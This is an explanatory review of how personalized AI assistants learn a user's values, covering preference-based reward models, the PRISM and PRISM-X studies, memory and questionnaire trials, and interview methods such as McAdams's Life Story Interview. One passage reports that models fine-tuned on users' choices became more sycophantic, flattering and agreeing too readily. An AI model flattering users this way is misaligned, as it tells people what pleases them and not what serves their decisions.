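# Interviewing one person to learn their values for a personalized AI assistant

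## Personalized assistants and three traditions of interviewing

A personalized AI assistant is a language model that adjusts its behaviour to one user. It needs information about what that person values, how they think through decisions and which answers they like. Most of this information now comes from the replies users pick or rate, the questionnaires they fill in and their past chats. Interviewing is a much older way to find out what someone cares about, and historians, sociologists, psychologists and survey designers have each developed methods for it.

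Many people could ask an AI assistant, "My mother is 81 and lives alone. She fell last week. What should I do?" In a September 2025 survey for Pew Research Center's *Family Caregiving in an Aging America* (2026), 24% of American adults with a parent aged 65 or older called themselves that parent's caregiver. Two hypothetical users, Joan and Farid, send this request word for word. Joan wants to hear about grab rails, a fall alarm and a few hours of paid help a week, because she thinks her mother should keep running her own life in her own house. Farid assumes his mother will move in with him, and wants to know how to fit out a room and what to tell his employer. Both are reasonable, but a reply that suits one would seem irrelevant to the other, and perhaps faintly insulting.

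Joan and Farid differ in their values. A value is something a person holds to be important across many situations, such as independence or loyalty to family. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance" that guide a person's life. The paper distinguishes values from beliefs, which concern what is true, and from preferences, which concern what a person chooses over something else. A preference ranks particular options, as when Joan prefers the reply about grab rails to the reply about moving house. Her reasoning is the steps she takes from her values, and her beliefs about her mother's balance and her own bank account, to that ranking.

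The distinction matters because people can have the same preference for different reasons. A third user might also pick the grab rails, but only because her flat has no spare room. In a bigger flat her preference would flip, while Joan's would stay the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that a preference is a "thin" concept because it ranks two options without including the reasons for the ranking. A model without those reasons is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways that person would endorse. The paper models a human decision in stages. A person first evaluates the options separately under each value she cares about (such as her mother's independence, her mother's safety and her own job), then weighs those evaluations against one another, then acts. Sometimes the weighing produces no ranking, as in the paper's example of a choice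 between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom.

Preferences also change as people learn more. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes preferences as depending on a person's current understanding of the options, whereas values are supposed to be what the person really cares about. If Joan learns that a small stroke caused the fall, she may change her mind about the house overnight without valuing independence any less.

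Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, has often failed to distinguish values from preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. Their sample probably exaggerates this habit somewhat, because they built it from papers citing four founding works closely tied to training models on human feedback, where a heavy reliance on preferences is likely. Still, the papers are widely cited, and using preferences this way is a problem because, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out, a preference combines a person's values with every other influence on the choice. Joan, for example, may have picked the reply about grab rails because it was shorter.

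### What an assistant can be given about a user

The easiest information to collect is a rating, such as a thumbs-up on a single reply. A pairwise comparison, in which a person chooses which of two responses they prefer, is almost as easy to collect. Developers use such judgments to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then adjust the assistant to produce responses that score well. They usually pool the judgments of many people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of three users, one who likes a formal style, one who likes a casual style and one who likes technical answers. Pooling their judgments erases these differences. A personalized reward model instead scores responses for a particular user.

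That requires data from the particular user, which is usually scarce. For one of its two test sets, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 100 or 150 comparisons for each person in the main training data and 50 for each newcomer. Each comparison was a choice between two summaries of a Reddit post. Fifty such choices might reveal a taste for brevity, but they probably wouldn't reveal what Farid thinks he owes his mother.

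A questionnaire measures values more directly. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which presents 40 short sketches of people, such as a man who thinks it is important always to be polite. The respondent rates on a six-point scale how much each person is like her, and the answers yield scores on ten values. A later version has 57 items and covers 19 values. These scores, or a paragraph summarizing them, form a value profile that a developer can give to a model.

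Chat history requires no extra effort from the user. Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, averaging about 159 messages each, and then had a language model predict their questionnaire scores from the chats. The predictions agreed moderately well with the participants' own answers, but they consistently overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. In the case of the mother who fell, that error would push the assistant toward Joan's answer even when Farid is asking.

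An assistant that stores more about Joan also won't necessarily give her better replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators compared replies that drew on stored memories of the user with replies that did not. They preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the reply without it in 41.9%. When the researchers told the models to use memory aggressively, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The comparisons covered only cases where memory substantially changed the reply, so they don't represent everyday chat. Under ordinary instructions, the result also depended on which company's model wrote the replies.

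Developers can use information about a user in a few ways, however they collect it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) groups these as prompting (put a description of the user into the model's instructions), retrieval (search a store of notes about the user and insert what seems relevant) and personalized alignment (build the user's preferences into training). Training can change the model's behavior more deeply, but it costs more, needs more data per person and risks fitting a user's quirks too closely.

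The remaining source is an interview. Most relevant interviews are semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer plans some questions and adds others in response to the answers. The interviewer may be a human or a language model that conducts the conversation by text or voice. Researchers often judge how informative an interview was by building a simulated respondent, which some call a digital twin. This is a language model that receives one person's data and has to answer as that person would. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), for example, tests whether a model can predict from one-hour interviews how 46 adults would answer questions about dilemmas. A simulated respondent would imitate Joan, whereas she wants an assistant to help with her mother. But if a model with her transcript cannot predict what she would choose, the transcript probably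 gives her assistant little useful information about her values either.

### Three kinds of interview

Oral history is the most public of the traditions. According to the Oral History Association's *OHA Core Principles*, the term covers both the interview and the resulting recording, and the purpose of oral history is to gather and preserve meaningful information about the past. Some interviews follow a whole life; others concern an event the interviewee knew at first hand. Oral historians call the interviewee a narrator, a term that reflects the interviewee's role in shaping the interview. The interviewer prepares and asks the questions, and the narrator decides what is relevant or fit to share. According to a guide from Smith College, someone then transcribes, summarizes or indexes the recording and places it in a library or archive, where people who never met the narrator can use it.

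Good practice in oral history mostly concerns how the interviewer conducts the work. It requires careful preparation, a transparent process, consent that continues from first contact to final product, and attention to who holds power in the interview. An earlier statement, *Principles and Best Practices*, adds a duty to preserve the integrity of the narrator's perspective and to recognize that the interview is subjective. An oral historian could meet all these standards while recording Farid on how his family has looked after its old people, and still not know what he would do about the spare room.

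Life-history interviewing comes closer to what an assistant needs. Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World* describes it as a way to explore how people came to adopt particular values, ideas, skills and abilities. It produces an account of one life, usually for research, which a scholar then interprets. The sociological branch goes back to W. I. Thomas and Florian Znaniecki. The encyclopedia article *Life history (sociology)* recounts that they employed a Polish immigrant to write his life story and then analysed it. American sociologists used the method less as quantitative work spread, but it revived in the 1970s with studies of bakers and fishermen. A sociologist judges such an account by whether it presents the person's experience as that person defines it, so a transcript must leave out the interviewer's interpretations.

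Psychologists collect life stories to study narrative identity, which *Narrative Identity* (McAdams and McLean) describes as a person's internalized and evolving life story, joining a reconstructed past to an imagined future. In *The Life Story Interview*, McAdams begins by telling interviewees that the story is selective and that there are no right or wrong answers. This branch does make some predictions. For instance, researchers have found that people who describe growth when they look back on their lives report greater well-being, even after accounting for personality traits and demographics. But this pattern across many people doesn't predict which of two care arrangements a given interviewee will pick.

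Cognitive interviewing has the narrower purpose of testing survey questions. The University of Michigan's *Cognitive Interviewing* defines it as a method for finding out whether a question conveys to respondents the meaning its author intended. The interviewer has people answer the question, then probes how they understood it and came to their answer. (The investigative cognitive interview, which police use to help witnesses remember, is a different method.) Samples are small, typically 20 to 50 people according to CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing*, because the aim is to identify problems, not to estimate how many people hold a view. The findings are usually about the question, and a study succeeds if it shows how respondents interpreted it and where it causes misunderstanding. Joan and Farid might both agree that children have a duty to care for an ill parent, but Joan might be thinking of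 paying for a good nurse and Farid of sharing a house. A cognitive interviewer would notice the difference and recommend different wording, but would not try to work out what either of them should do about a mother who has fallen.

Oral history and life-history interviewing aim at understanding more than prediction, and cognitive interviewing is used to fix questionnaires. None of these traditions was developed to produce training data, and some of their strengths make them harder to use for that purpose. If narrators decide what is worth telling, two good interviews may have few topics in common, which makes it harder for a developer to compare users or check a model's guesses against a fixed set of answers.

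### One person instead of a group

Instead of questioning a user, an assistant could infer her values from a group she belongs to. How well that works depends on the group and the issue. In Chinese data from 2018, 98% of about 3,000 people agreed that children have a duty to care for an ill parent (World Values Survey, 2023), so a guess from nationality would almost never be wrong. In South Korea, 58% agreed, 32% neither agreed nor disagreed and 10% disagreed (World Values Survey, 2024). The figures for Mongolia, from a separate World Values Survey (2024) file, are 60%, 21% and 19%. In either country, a guess from nationality would be wrong about four times in ten. Even unanimous agreement on the duty would not settle whether the mother should move in.

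*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) proposes individualistic alignment, which means fitting a model to one person's values without first sorting people by country, age or religion. To study part of this problem, the researchers turned the World Values Survey answers of some 93,000 people into plain statements. A model reads a sample of one person's statements and must predict that person's answers to other questions. When each question had two possible answers, leading models of 2024 were right 55% to 65% of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 65.0% of the time. The best model the researchers trained on the survey data reached 74.7%, so the statements did hold usable information about the individual that models without this training failed to extract. Demographic facts alone could not replace the person's own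 statements.

Accuracy scores in this area can easily mislead. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 14 language-model "experts" to condense the survey answers of 480 people into written profiles, then had simulated respondents fill in the same survey from those profiles. They matched the real answers 90.8% of the time, but the profiles already contained those answers in condensed form. When the researchers withheld a whole area of values and asked for predictions about it, accuracy dropped to 57.4%, even under a lenient rule that accepts any answer in the right region of the scale. An assistant has to work out what a person would say next, which is much harder than restoring what she has already said.

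A personalized assistant also has to pick out which of the user's values are relevant to a request. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) compared several ways of giving a model information about a user. Selecting the values relevant to the request worked best, ahead of using demographic facts or supplying the user's complete value profile.

Whether an interview would serve Joan and Farid better than a record of their clicks depends partly on what one takes values to be, and researchers hold three views. The first is that people reveal their values through their choices, so a developer should collect comparisons, let a reward model find the pattern, and treat what people say about themselves as a supplement at most. The second is that choices reveal too little about people's reasons, so an assistant should ask for stories and reasons, which can also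 apply to situations nobody has yet put to the user. The third is that Joan may have had no settled ranking until someone asked. Her answer would then be a constructed preference, one she formed while answering, so the way the question was asked would shape it and the interviewer would help make the values she reports. The three views differ on six points: whether an interview predicts what a person will choose; whether people know their own reasons well enough to report them; how strongly answers depend on who or what asks the questions and how (interviewer effects); how memory affects the account people give of their lives; when further interviewing starts to add little that is new (saturation); and what Joan would have to consent to before a developer could use a conversation about her mother as material for a model.

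## The case for learning from a person's choices between answers

Suppose Joan's assistant shows her two replies about her mother and she picks the one about grab rails. That takes her perhaps twenty seconds. She doesn't need to describe herself well or guess how her principles would apply to a reply she hasn't seen. A developer can see from her choice which reply she prefers, but with only her questionnaire scores would still have to work out what kind of reply fits those scores.

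General statements also seem to be a poor guide to particular choices. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people how important it was that a language model have qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. After each conversation, they asked the same people which of these qualities had made them choose their favourite reply. The two ratings correlated only weakly. This finding is suggestive at best, because the researchers suspect that the design of the task explains some of the gap, and because a person's account of why she chose something is itself a self-description. Someone who holds this view can still think that what people say about themselves is useful, as long as she thinks the assistant should go by what Joan picks when it conflicts with what Joan says.

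### From a choice to a score

A developer has a model write two responses to the same request, and the user picks one. The developer then trains a personalized reward model until it tends to score the responses she picked above the ones she didn't. The developer can use the scores to train the assistant, or have the assistant draft several responses and send the one that scores highest.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

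P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r_u(first) − r_u(second))

Here r_u is user u's reward, and sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have the same reward, the user picks each with probability 50%. If the rewards differ by 1, the user picks the higher one with probability 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a difference of 2 raises this to about 88%. Under this model, Joan will therefore sometimes pick the response she likes less.

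*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards of 101 and 100 predict the same choice as rewards of 1 and 0, because only the difference between the two rewards matters. So a comparison can show which reply Joan prefers, but not whether she thought either was any good.

A separate reward model for every user would need far more choices than most people will ever make. The usual solution is to build r_u from components that all users share and to learn only the weights separately for each person. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, write this as

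r_u = w_1 × φ_1 + w_2 × φ_2 + …

where each φ scores a response on one component and each w is how much that component counts for user u.

Suppose the two components are how far a reply helps a parent live alone and how far it brings the family under one roof. The reply about grab rails scores 3 and 1, and the reply about fitting out a room scores 1 and 3. Joan's weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so her reward is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 for the grab rails and 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 for the room. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that she will pick the grab rails about 73% of the time. Farid has the opposite weights, so it predicts that he will pick them about 27% of the time. If a developer pools the two users and the weights settle at 0.5 and 0.5, both replies get a reward of 2. The model then predicts that each user will pick the grab rails half the time, even though their preferences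 are clear and opposite.

Each new choice changes the weights in proportion to the probability the model had given to the reply Joan did not pick, so surprising choices change them more. If she picks the grab rails, as expected, that probability is 0.27. If she picks the room, it is 0.73, and the change is nearly three times as large.

Real components don't have such clear names, because training finds whatever directions help to predict choices, and one of them may well mix warmth with length. The weights are also uncertain when someone has made few choices or contradictory ones, so Lee and colleagues represent each user as a spread of possible positions rather than a single point, and make training rely less on the uncertain estimates.

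### Whose choices

Most research on individual preferences now draws on PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about their background, described their values in their own words, and wrote instructions for how an AI system should behave. They then held up to six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. Researchers can convert the ratings into comparisons between answers.

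All the participants spoke English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that people wouldn't favor answers for their length. That was sensible, but 50 words is very little room for advice about a mother who has fallen, and an answer that short is likely to leave out the considerations on which Joan and Farid differ.

A deeper problem is that a person's choices can't reveal values that none of the candidate answers express. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday requests with replies chosen to express different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English, and the models' answers matched the values of only 41% of the people.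 Nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four replies in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. The researchers give the example of a grieving user who would like a reply that draws on faith, a preference that no number of choices will reveal if all the candidates are secular. Likewise, if every candidate assumes that the mother will stay in her own house, Farid's choices will only show which advice about grab rails he prefers, not whether he agrees with that assumption.

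Asking a single model to write four replies that represented diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60%. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 44% of its annotations, participants also explained their choice in writing.

### How well the scores predict new choices

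Researchers test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training, where guessing is right half the time. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that reads a user's past choices and describes what she seems to want in the present situation. The model turns that description into a weighted list of criteria and scores both responses against it. The researchers tested it on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare chatbots' replies. They used versions of both datasets that earlier researchers had filtered to keep the users who were hardest to predict and most suitable for personalization. Accuracy was 65.3% to 66.2% on PRISM and 72.7% to 73.4% on Chatbot Arena, depending on the size of the model. It rose to 68.1% and 75.9% when the smaller model scored each response 16 times for the user and added scores based on eight similar users.

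PerSPL, from October 2026, addresses the shortage of labels by using unjudged replies, which a model can write by the thousand, while users compare replies slowly. It first trains on a user's few real choices, then predicts which unjudged replies she would like or dislike, discards the low-confidence predictions, and trains again on the rest together with her real choices. This works only if scores for different requests are comparable. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't guarantee that, so the training also pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero.

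| Choices by real people | Source | One model for everyone | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, filtered | Zhang and colleagues | 63.3% | 65.3% (68.1% with repeated scoring) |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | Zhang and colleagues | 67.2% | 72.7% (75.9% with repeated scoring) |
| Chatbot Arena, new users | Xu and colleagues | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Reddit summaries, new users | Xu and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |

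The two sets of Chatbot Arena figures come from different selections of users, so figures in different rows are not very comparable. In every row, most of the accuracy above 50% comes from what users have in common, and personalization adds two to nine points. Some of that gain may come from better scoring methods rather than knowledge of the person.

One of P-GenRM's own results suggests that knowledge of the person does matter. When the researchers replaced the user's own history with those of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. But a history also shows what someone talks about, and a model can use that without learning what she likes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this by swapping the labels in a user's history, so that every reply she had chosen appeared as the one she had rejected, as if she had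 the opposite taste. Reward models that read the history as part of their prompt still kept about 86% of their correct predictions. The researchers' alternative uses each past choice to adjust a small part of the model's weights, with the chosen and rejected replies pushing in opposite directions. With this method, swapping the labels changed 78% of the correct predictions, and accuracy was up to 5.9 points higher than with the best existing method.

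*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, November 2026) casts more doubt on the whole approach. The researchers split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, deleting the deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted her choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's. The method can detect individual differences, because accuracy rose from 54% to about 83% when the researchers planted an artificial strong preference in the PRISM data. They acknowledge that real preferences might be weaker or take a form that their method misses. These results and P-GenRM's can both be right, because P-GenRM rereads the text of past conversations for each request, while this method uses fixed numerical summaries of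 the responses. But anyone who says that a reward model has captured an individual should have to check whether that person's own weights predict her choices better than a stranger's do.

The same researchers also found a problem in the public code for LoRe, an influential personalized reward model. The code formatted chosen replies as ordinary text and rejected replies as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could tell them apart by punctuation. When the researchers fixed the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

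### Simulated users and the original people

Many of the highest scores in this field come from tests on simulated users. PersonalLLM, a popular benchmark, creates each user by mixing several existing reward models in random proportions. The UF-P benchmarks create users who judge responses by different dimensions of quality. Wang and colleagues used only these benchmarks, so their gain in accuracy has yet to be shown for real people. In Xu and colleagues' tests, PerSPL scored 95.7% on PersonalLLM but 70.7% on real people's choices between Reddit summaries.

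A method that models each user with shared components and personal weights might do so well on PersonalLLM because the benchmark's simulated users are built the same way, as weighted sums of scores. A real person may choose differently on another day, or defend a choice she never made. Success with simulated users shows that a method can recover a formula from its outputs, which is worth checking before paying participants, but it doesn't show that the method has learned a real person's values.

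The most direct test is to have a person try a personalized model trained on their own choices. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for *PRISM-X* in September 2025, with 530 of the original PRISM participants. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model. The researchers had fine-tuned another on everyone's pooled choices, and a third in much the same way but with a learned code for each participant. The last model had a description of the participant in its prompt, either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a summary of the participant's stated preferences and past choices.

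Participants who compared one reply from each model preferred the individually fine-tuned model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, the ordinary model in 22.0% and the model with the description in 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the individually fine-tuned model 5.8 points above the ordinary model on a 100-point scale, but only 1.5 points above the pooled model.

This is the best evidence for learning from choices, since models trained on choices beat a model that had a written description of the person. But it is much weaker evidence for learning from *one person's* choices. The comparison was also unfavorable to the description. The researchers used fairly small models and expect leading models to make better use of it. The models with descriptions also wrote the shortest replies, which explained most of their disadvantage. Each additional 100 characters in a first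 reply raised the odds that a participant would choose it by 57%.

The fine-tuned models were more sycophantic, meaning that they flattered and agreed too readily, and participants also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic replies, even after the researchers accounted for length. An assistant trained on Farid's choices might learn that he likes being told he is a devoted son, which is a real preference of his but doesn't help decide where his mother should live.

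Some kinds of behaviour are poor substitutes for a deliberate choice. The model that a participant wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred only 30% to 39% of the time. A developer who replaced comparisons with clicks and time spent would be collecting rather different information.

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from a profile. The simulated participants ranked the four models in nearly the same overall order as the real ones, but were far less accurate about individuals. Given a real participant's four conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite 40.1% of the time, where chance is 25%. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it identified the participant's favourite 32.3% of the time, and it ranked whichever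 model came first in its input as the best in 44.9% of trials. Better simulations are surely possible, since GPT-4o is an old model by now and the researchers call their method naive.

### Stored memory and intake questionnaires

According to Kirk and colleagues, commercial assistants mostly rely on prompting instead, using instructions the user writes or summaries of earlier chats. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, participants in *PRISM-X* gave an average of 74 to methods that rely on what a user deliberately states or rates, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from other data, such as chat history or psychological traits.

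In September 2026, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Tailored to you*, a randomized trial of both memory and questionnaires. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships, so the conversations were similar to Joan's and Farid's. Everyone first completed a survey about their personality, circumstances and habits, which typically took 26 minutes. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The chatbot received a written summary of the person's survey answers in the survey group, a growing summary of the earlier sessions in the memory group, and neither in the control group. The analysis covered the 992 people who finished all five days and passed at least one attention check.

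Both personalized groups rated the chatbot as much more tailored to them than the control group did, the memory group by 0.67 standard deviations and the survey group by 0.79. But ratings of its usefulness and competence, and of how close people felt to it, rose over the week at about the same rate in all three groups. Personalization had no detectable effect on whether people regretted sharing information, how comfortable they were asking a chatbot for advice, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a test of over-reliance.

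The groups did differ in a few ways. After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group was. The likely cause is the instruction to personalize, which both groups' chatbots had received, because the memory group's chatbot had no memories yet. The survey group caught up over the following days. The number of personal details in people's messages grew faster in the memory group, although those people didn't report disclosing more. After a week of advice, people in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Most of these effects are small, and several come from exploratory analyses uncorrected for multiple comparisons.

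The trial gives only limited support for learning from choices. It shows that a chatbot can seem to know a person well without seeming more useful. But no group had a chatbot trained on its members' choices, and the trial measured how people felt about the advice, not whether it suited their values.

### When a stored preference applies

However an assistant learns a preference, it also has to recognize when that preference is irrelevant. Suppose it has correctly stored that Joan wants her mother to stay in her own home. Joan then asks for help on behalf of a colleague whose father longs to move in with him. Joan's preference hasn't changed, but it should not influence the answer.

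In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built a benchmark from cases like this. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the stored preference and the request stay the same, but the circumstances change so that the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. In one example, the user's stored preference is for single-origin coffee poured by hand, and he wants to know what he should get from a stall at a market. He has plenty of credit on his wristband in one situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

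The researchers tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the models had to pick from four prepared replies, they handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, they did so in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In 71% to 92% of pairs, they applied the preference in both situations. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply for the man with little credit, but when it wrote its own answer, it told him to skip the urn and have his coffee later at another shop.

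These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than users would find them. The researchers excluded any pair in which an answer covered both possibilities without committing to one, although many people would be satisfied with such an answer. Language models also wrote the situations and judged the results. But the pattern persisted when the researchers supplied fewer memories, presented them differently, or gave the models stricter instructions about when to use them.

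Learning from choices doesn't solve this problem. If Joan's mother falls again and breaks a hip, the record that Joan once picked the grab rails won't show whether her reason still holds.

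## The case for asking a person for stories and reasons

Joan could explain in a couple of minutes why she picked the grab rails. Suppose an interviewer asks, and she says that after her grandmother was widowed, she moved in with Joan's uncle, who did everything for her. Within a few months her grandmother had stopped cooking and phoning her friends, and one afternoon she asked Joan's permission to open a window. The interviewer asks whether the move was ever the right thing. Joan says it was by the last winter, when her grandmother no longer knew where she was at night and somebody had to be there.

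A developer could learn none of this from Joan's choice between two replies. The story shows what she thinks an old person stands to lose, and it includes an exception, which may be the most useful part for an assistant. If her mother breaks a hip but can still think clearly, Joan will probably want her back at home with more help. If her mother starts wandering at night, she probably won't. An assistant could make both guesses even if Joan had never compared replies about either situation.

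The best argument for interviewing is that reasons apply to more situations than rankings do. The user who picked the grab rails only because her flat has no spare room would look like Joan in any number of comparisons about their present circumstances, but a single question about a bigger flat would show the difference. A developer who learns from choices could also describe a bigger flat and have both women choose again, but would first have to guess that the size of the flat matters, out of hundreds of circumstances that might. People often mention such circumstances unprompted when they tell a story.

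In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who, when asked about her health, says she is too disabled to work, which also answers an unasked question about employment. They interviewed 1,052 Americans and found that the transcripts helped a model predict many of the participants' survey answers. For 200 participants, a language model checked whether the transcript stated or implied the person's answer to each of 150 survey questions. The transcripts did so for 70% of the questions about facts and behavior, but for only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes, and they stated the answer outright for just 1% of the attitude questions. An interviewer who wants to know someone's values can't rely on a general conversation about that person's life to bring them up.

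### The Life Story Interview

McAdams, a psychologist at Northwestern University, wrote an interview script that asks for both stories and values. It has seven parts and takes about two hours. He designed it to study how people understand who they are, so only one part is directly about values, and anything the other parts reveal about a person's values has to be partly inferred.

The interviewee first imagines her life as a book, gives titles to two to seven chapters, and explains how each led to the next. This takes 15 to 30 minutes. Her answers are weak evidence about her values, but they help the interviewer decide what to ask about. Someone who names her chapters after jobs may have different priorities from someone who names them after the people she lived with.

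She then describes eight scenes: a high point, a low point, a turning point, a good and a bad memory from childhood, a vivid memory from adult life, an occasion when she acted wisely, and a religious or mystical experience. For each, she explains what happened, who was there, what she thought and felt, and what the scene shows about her as a person. The details help an interviewer see what was at stake. Joan's story about the window would fit as a bad memory or a turning point. The scene about wisdom is especially useful because the interviewee has to choose something she did and approves of, and her description reveals some of her standards.

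In the third part, about the future, she describes the next chapter of her life, her hopes, and any long-running "life project," such as a hobby or something to do with her family. A project that has taken up her weekends for ten years is better evidence of what she cares about than a hope she has never acted on.

The fourth part covers her greatest challenge, a health crisis of her own or of a close relative, her greatest loss, and her greatest failure or regret. The health question would prompt Joan and Farid to talk about their mothers. Regrets are informative because a person who regrets something usually thinks she fell short of a standard. If Farid's worst regret is that he was abroad when his father died, that helps explain why he assumes his mother will move in.

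McAdams doesn't ask about beliefs and values directly until the fifth part of the interview. The interviewee then describes her ethical or religious outlook and her political views, tells the story of how they have changed, and names the most important value in human life. By then she has told a dozen or so stories, which the interviewer can compare with her principles. If Joan names family loyalty as the most important value, the interviewer can ask how that fits with what she said about her uncle. McAdams's script doesn't include this question, but it allows interviewers to ask for clarification at any point.

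In the sixth part, the interviewee looks for a theme that runs through her whole story. According to Nautilus, redemption is a common one. A theme would be convenient for a developer because it is short, but it is her own summary, and she may have left out whatever didn't fit. In the last part, she reflects on the interview and how it has affected her. A developer should keep this answer, because someone who says that a question made her see her mother differently may have changed her mind during the interview.

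The interviews of the American Voices Project, a study of everyday life in the United States, are about as long, with an average recording of 2.2 hours, but cover people's circumstances at much greater length. Interviewers first ask for the person's life story, then ask about daily routines, relationships, income and expenses, jobs, public benefits, housing, health, drug use and stress, politics, and finally identity and sources of meaning. A survey follows, which asks about topics such as discrimination and how much control people feel they have. The interviewers for the first national sample trained for several weeks. The project completed more than 2,700 interviews between 2019 and 2022, according to its paper *A novel qualitative data platform*.

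This protocol would show whether Joan can afford paid help and whether her brother lives nearby, which might not come up in a life story told in scenes. McAdams's interviewer would be more likely to hear about the window. An assistant needs both kinds of information, because advice that suits Joan's values is useless if she can't afford to follow it. It also needs to know what would change her mind, so an interviewer using McAdams's script would have to add a question about that.

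### Which answers are informative

People vary widely in how much they say when asked to tell their life story. *Personality Prediction from Life Stories using Language Models* (2025) used interviews in which 1,408 adults aged 55 to 64 told their life stories in four chapters. The transcripts averaged 2,513 words and ranged from 151 to 19,020.

However, length is a poor guide to how useful an answer is. Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, collected 343 interview transcripts from 14 research projects, on subjects from hospice care to school athletes, to find out which of the 16,940 answers had contributed to the published findings. A language model compared each answer with the results section of the project's paper and scored it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (quoted or a main source). It also rated the answers on qualities that textbooks and designers of interview software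 recommend. On a sample of 100 excerpts, its ratings agreed with those of experienced human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

Relevance to one of the project's research questions was by far the best predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in relevance went with an increase of 0.54 standard deviations in the score, with the other qualities held constant. Personal meaning, or how far an answer shows why a belief or experience matters to the person, came second with a coefficient of 0.14. Specific detail and length each had a coefficient of about 0.05. Clarity and the use of unpredictable words had no detectable effect, although designers of AI interviewers often measure both.

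The result for relevance is nearly circular, since researchers write their results sections to answer their research questions. The result for personal meaning is more interesting and supports asking people why something matters to them. But the 14 projects studied groups of people or institutions, and an answer that contributes little to a paper on hospice care might be what one person's assistant needs. For a values interview, the equivalent of a research question would be something like "When does Joan think safety should outweigh independence?"

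Ivey and colleagues also compared interviewing techniques. Follow-up, direct and indirect questions produced the most useful answers, ahead of requests for specifics and attempts to restate what the person meant. Efforts to build rapport ranked lower, though their benefit may only appear later in the interview. Interviewers may ask follow-up questions mostly when someone has already started to say something useful, so the comparison can't show that these questions caused the better answers.

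### How an AI interviewer follows a guide

An AI interviewer has to cover a fixed set of subjects while responding to what people say. Park and colleagues gave theirs a shortened version of the American Voices script, with a time limit for each question. It read each scripted question aloud, word for word. After every answer, a language model wrote a short assessment of whether the question had achieved its purpose, and then either asked a follow-up question or moved on. For example, if a person said she was a dentist, it moved on. If she said she had enjoyed nature as a child in New Hampshire, it asked about trails or other outdoor places she remembered. It was instructed not to press anyone who explicitly refused to answer for privacy reasons.

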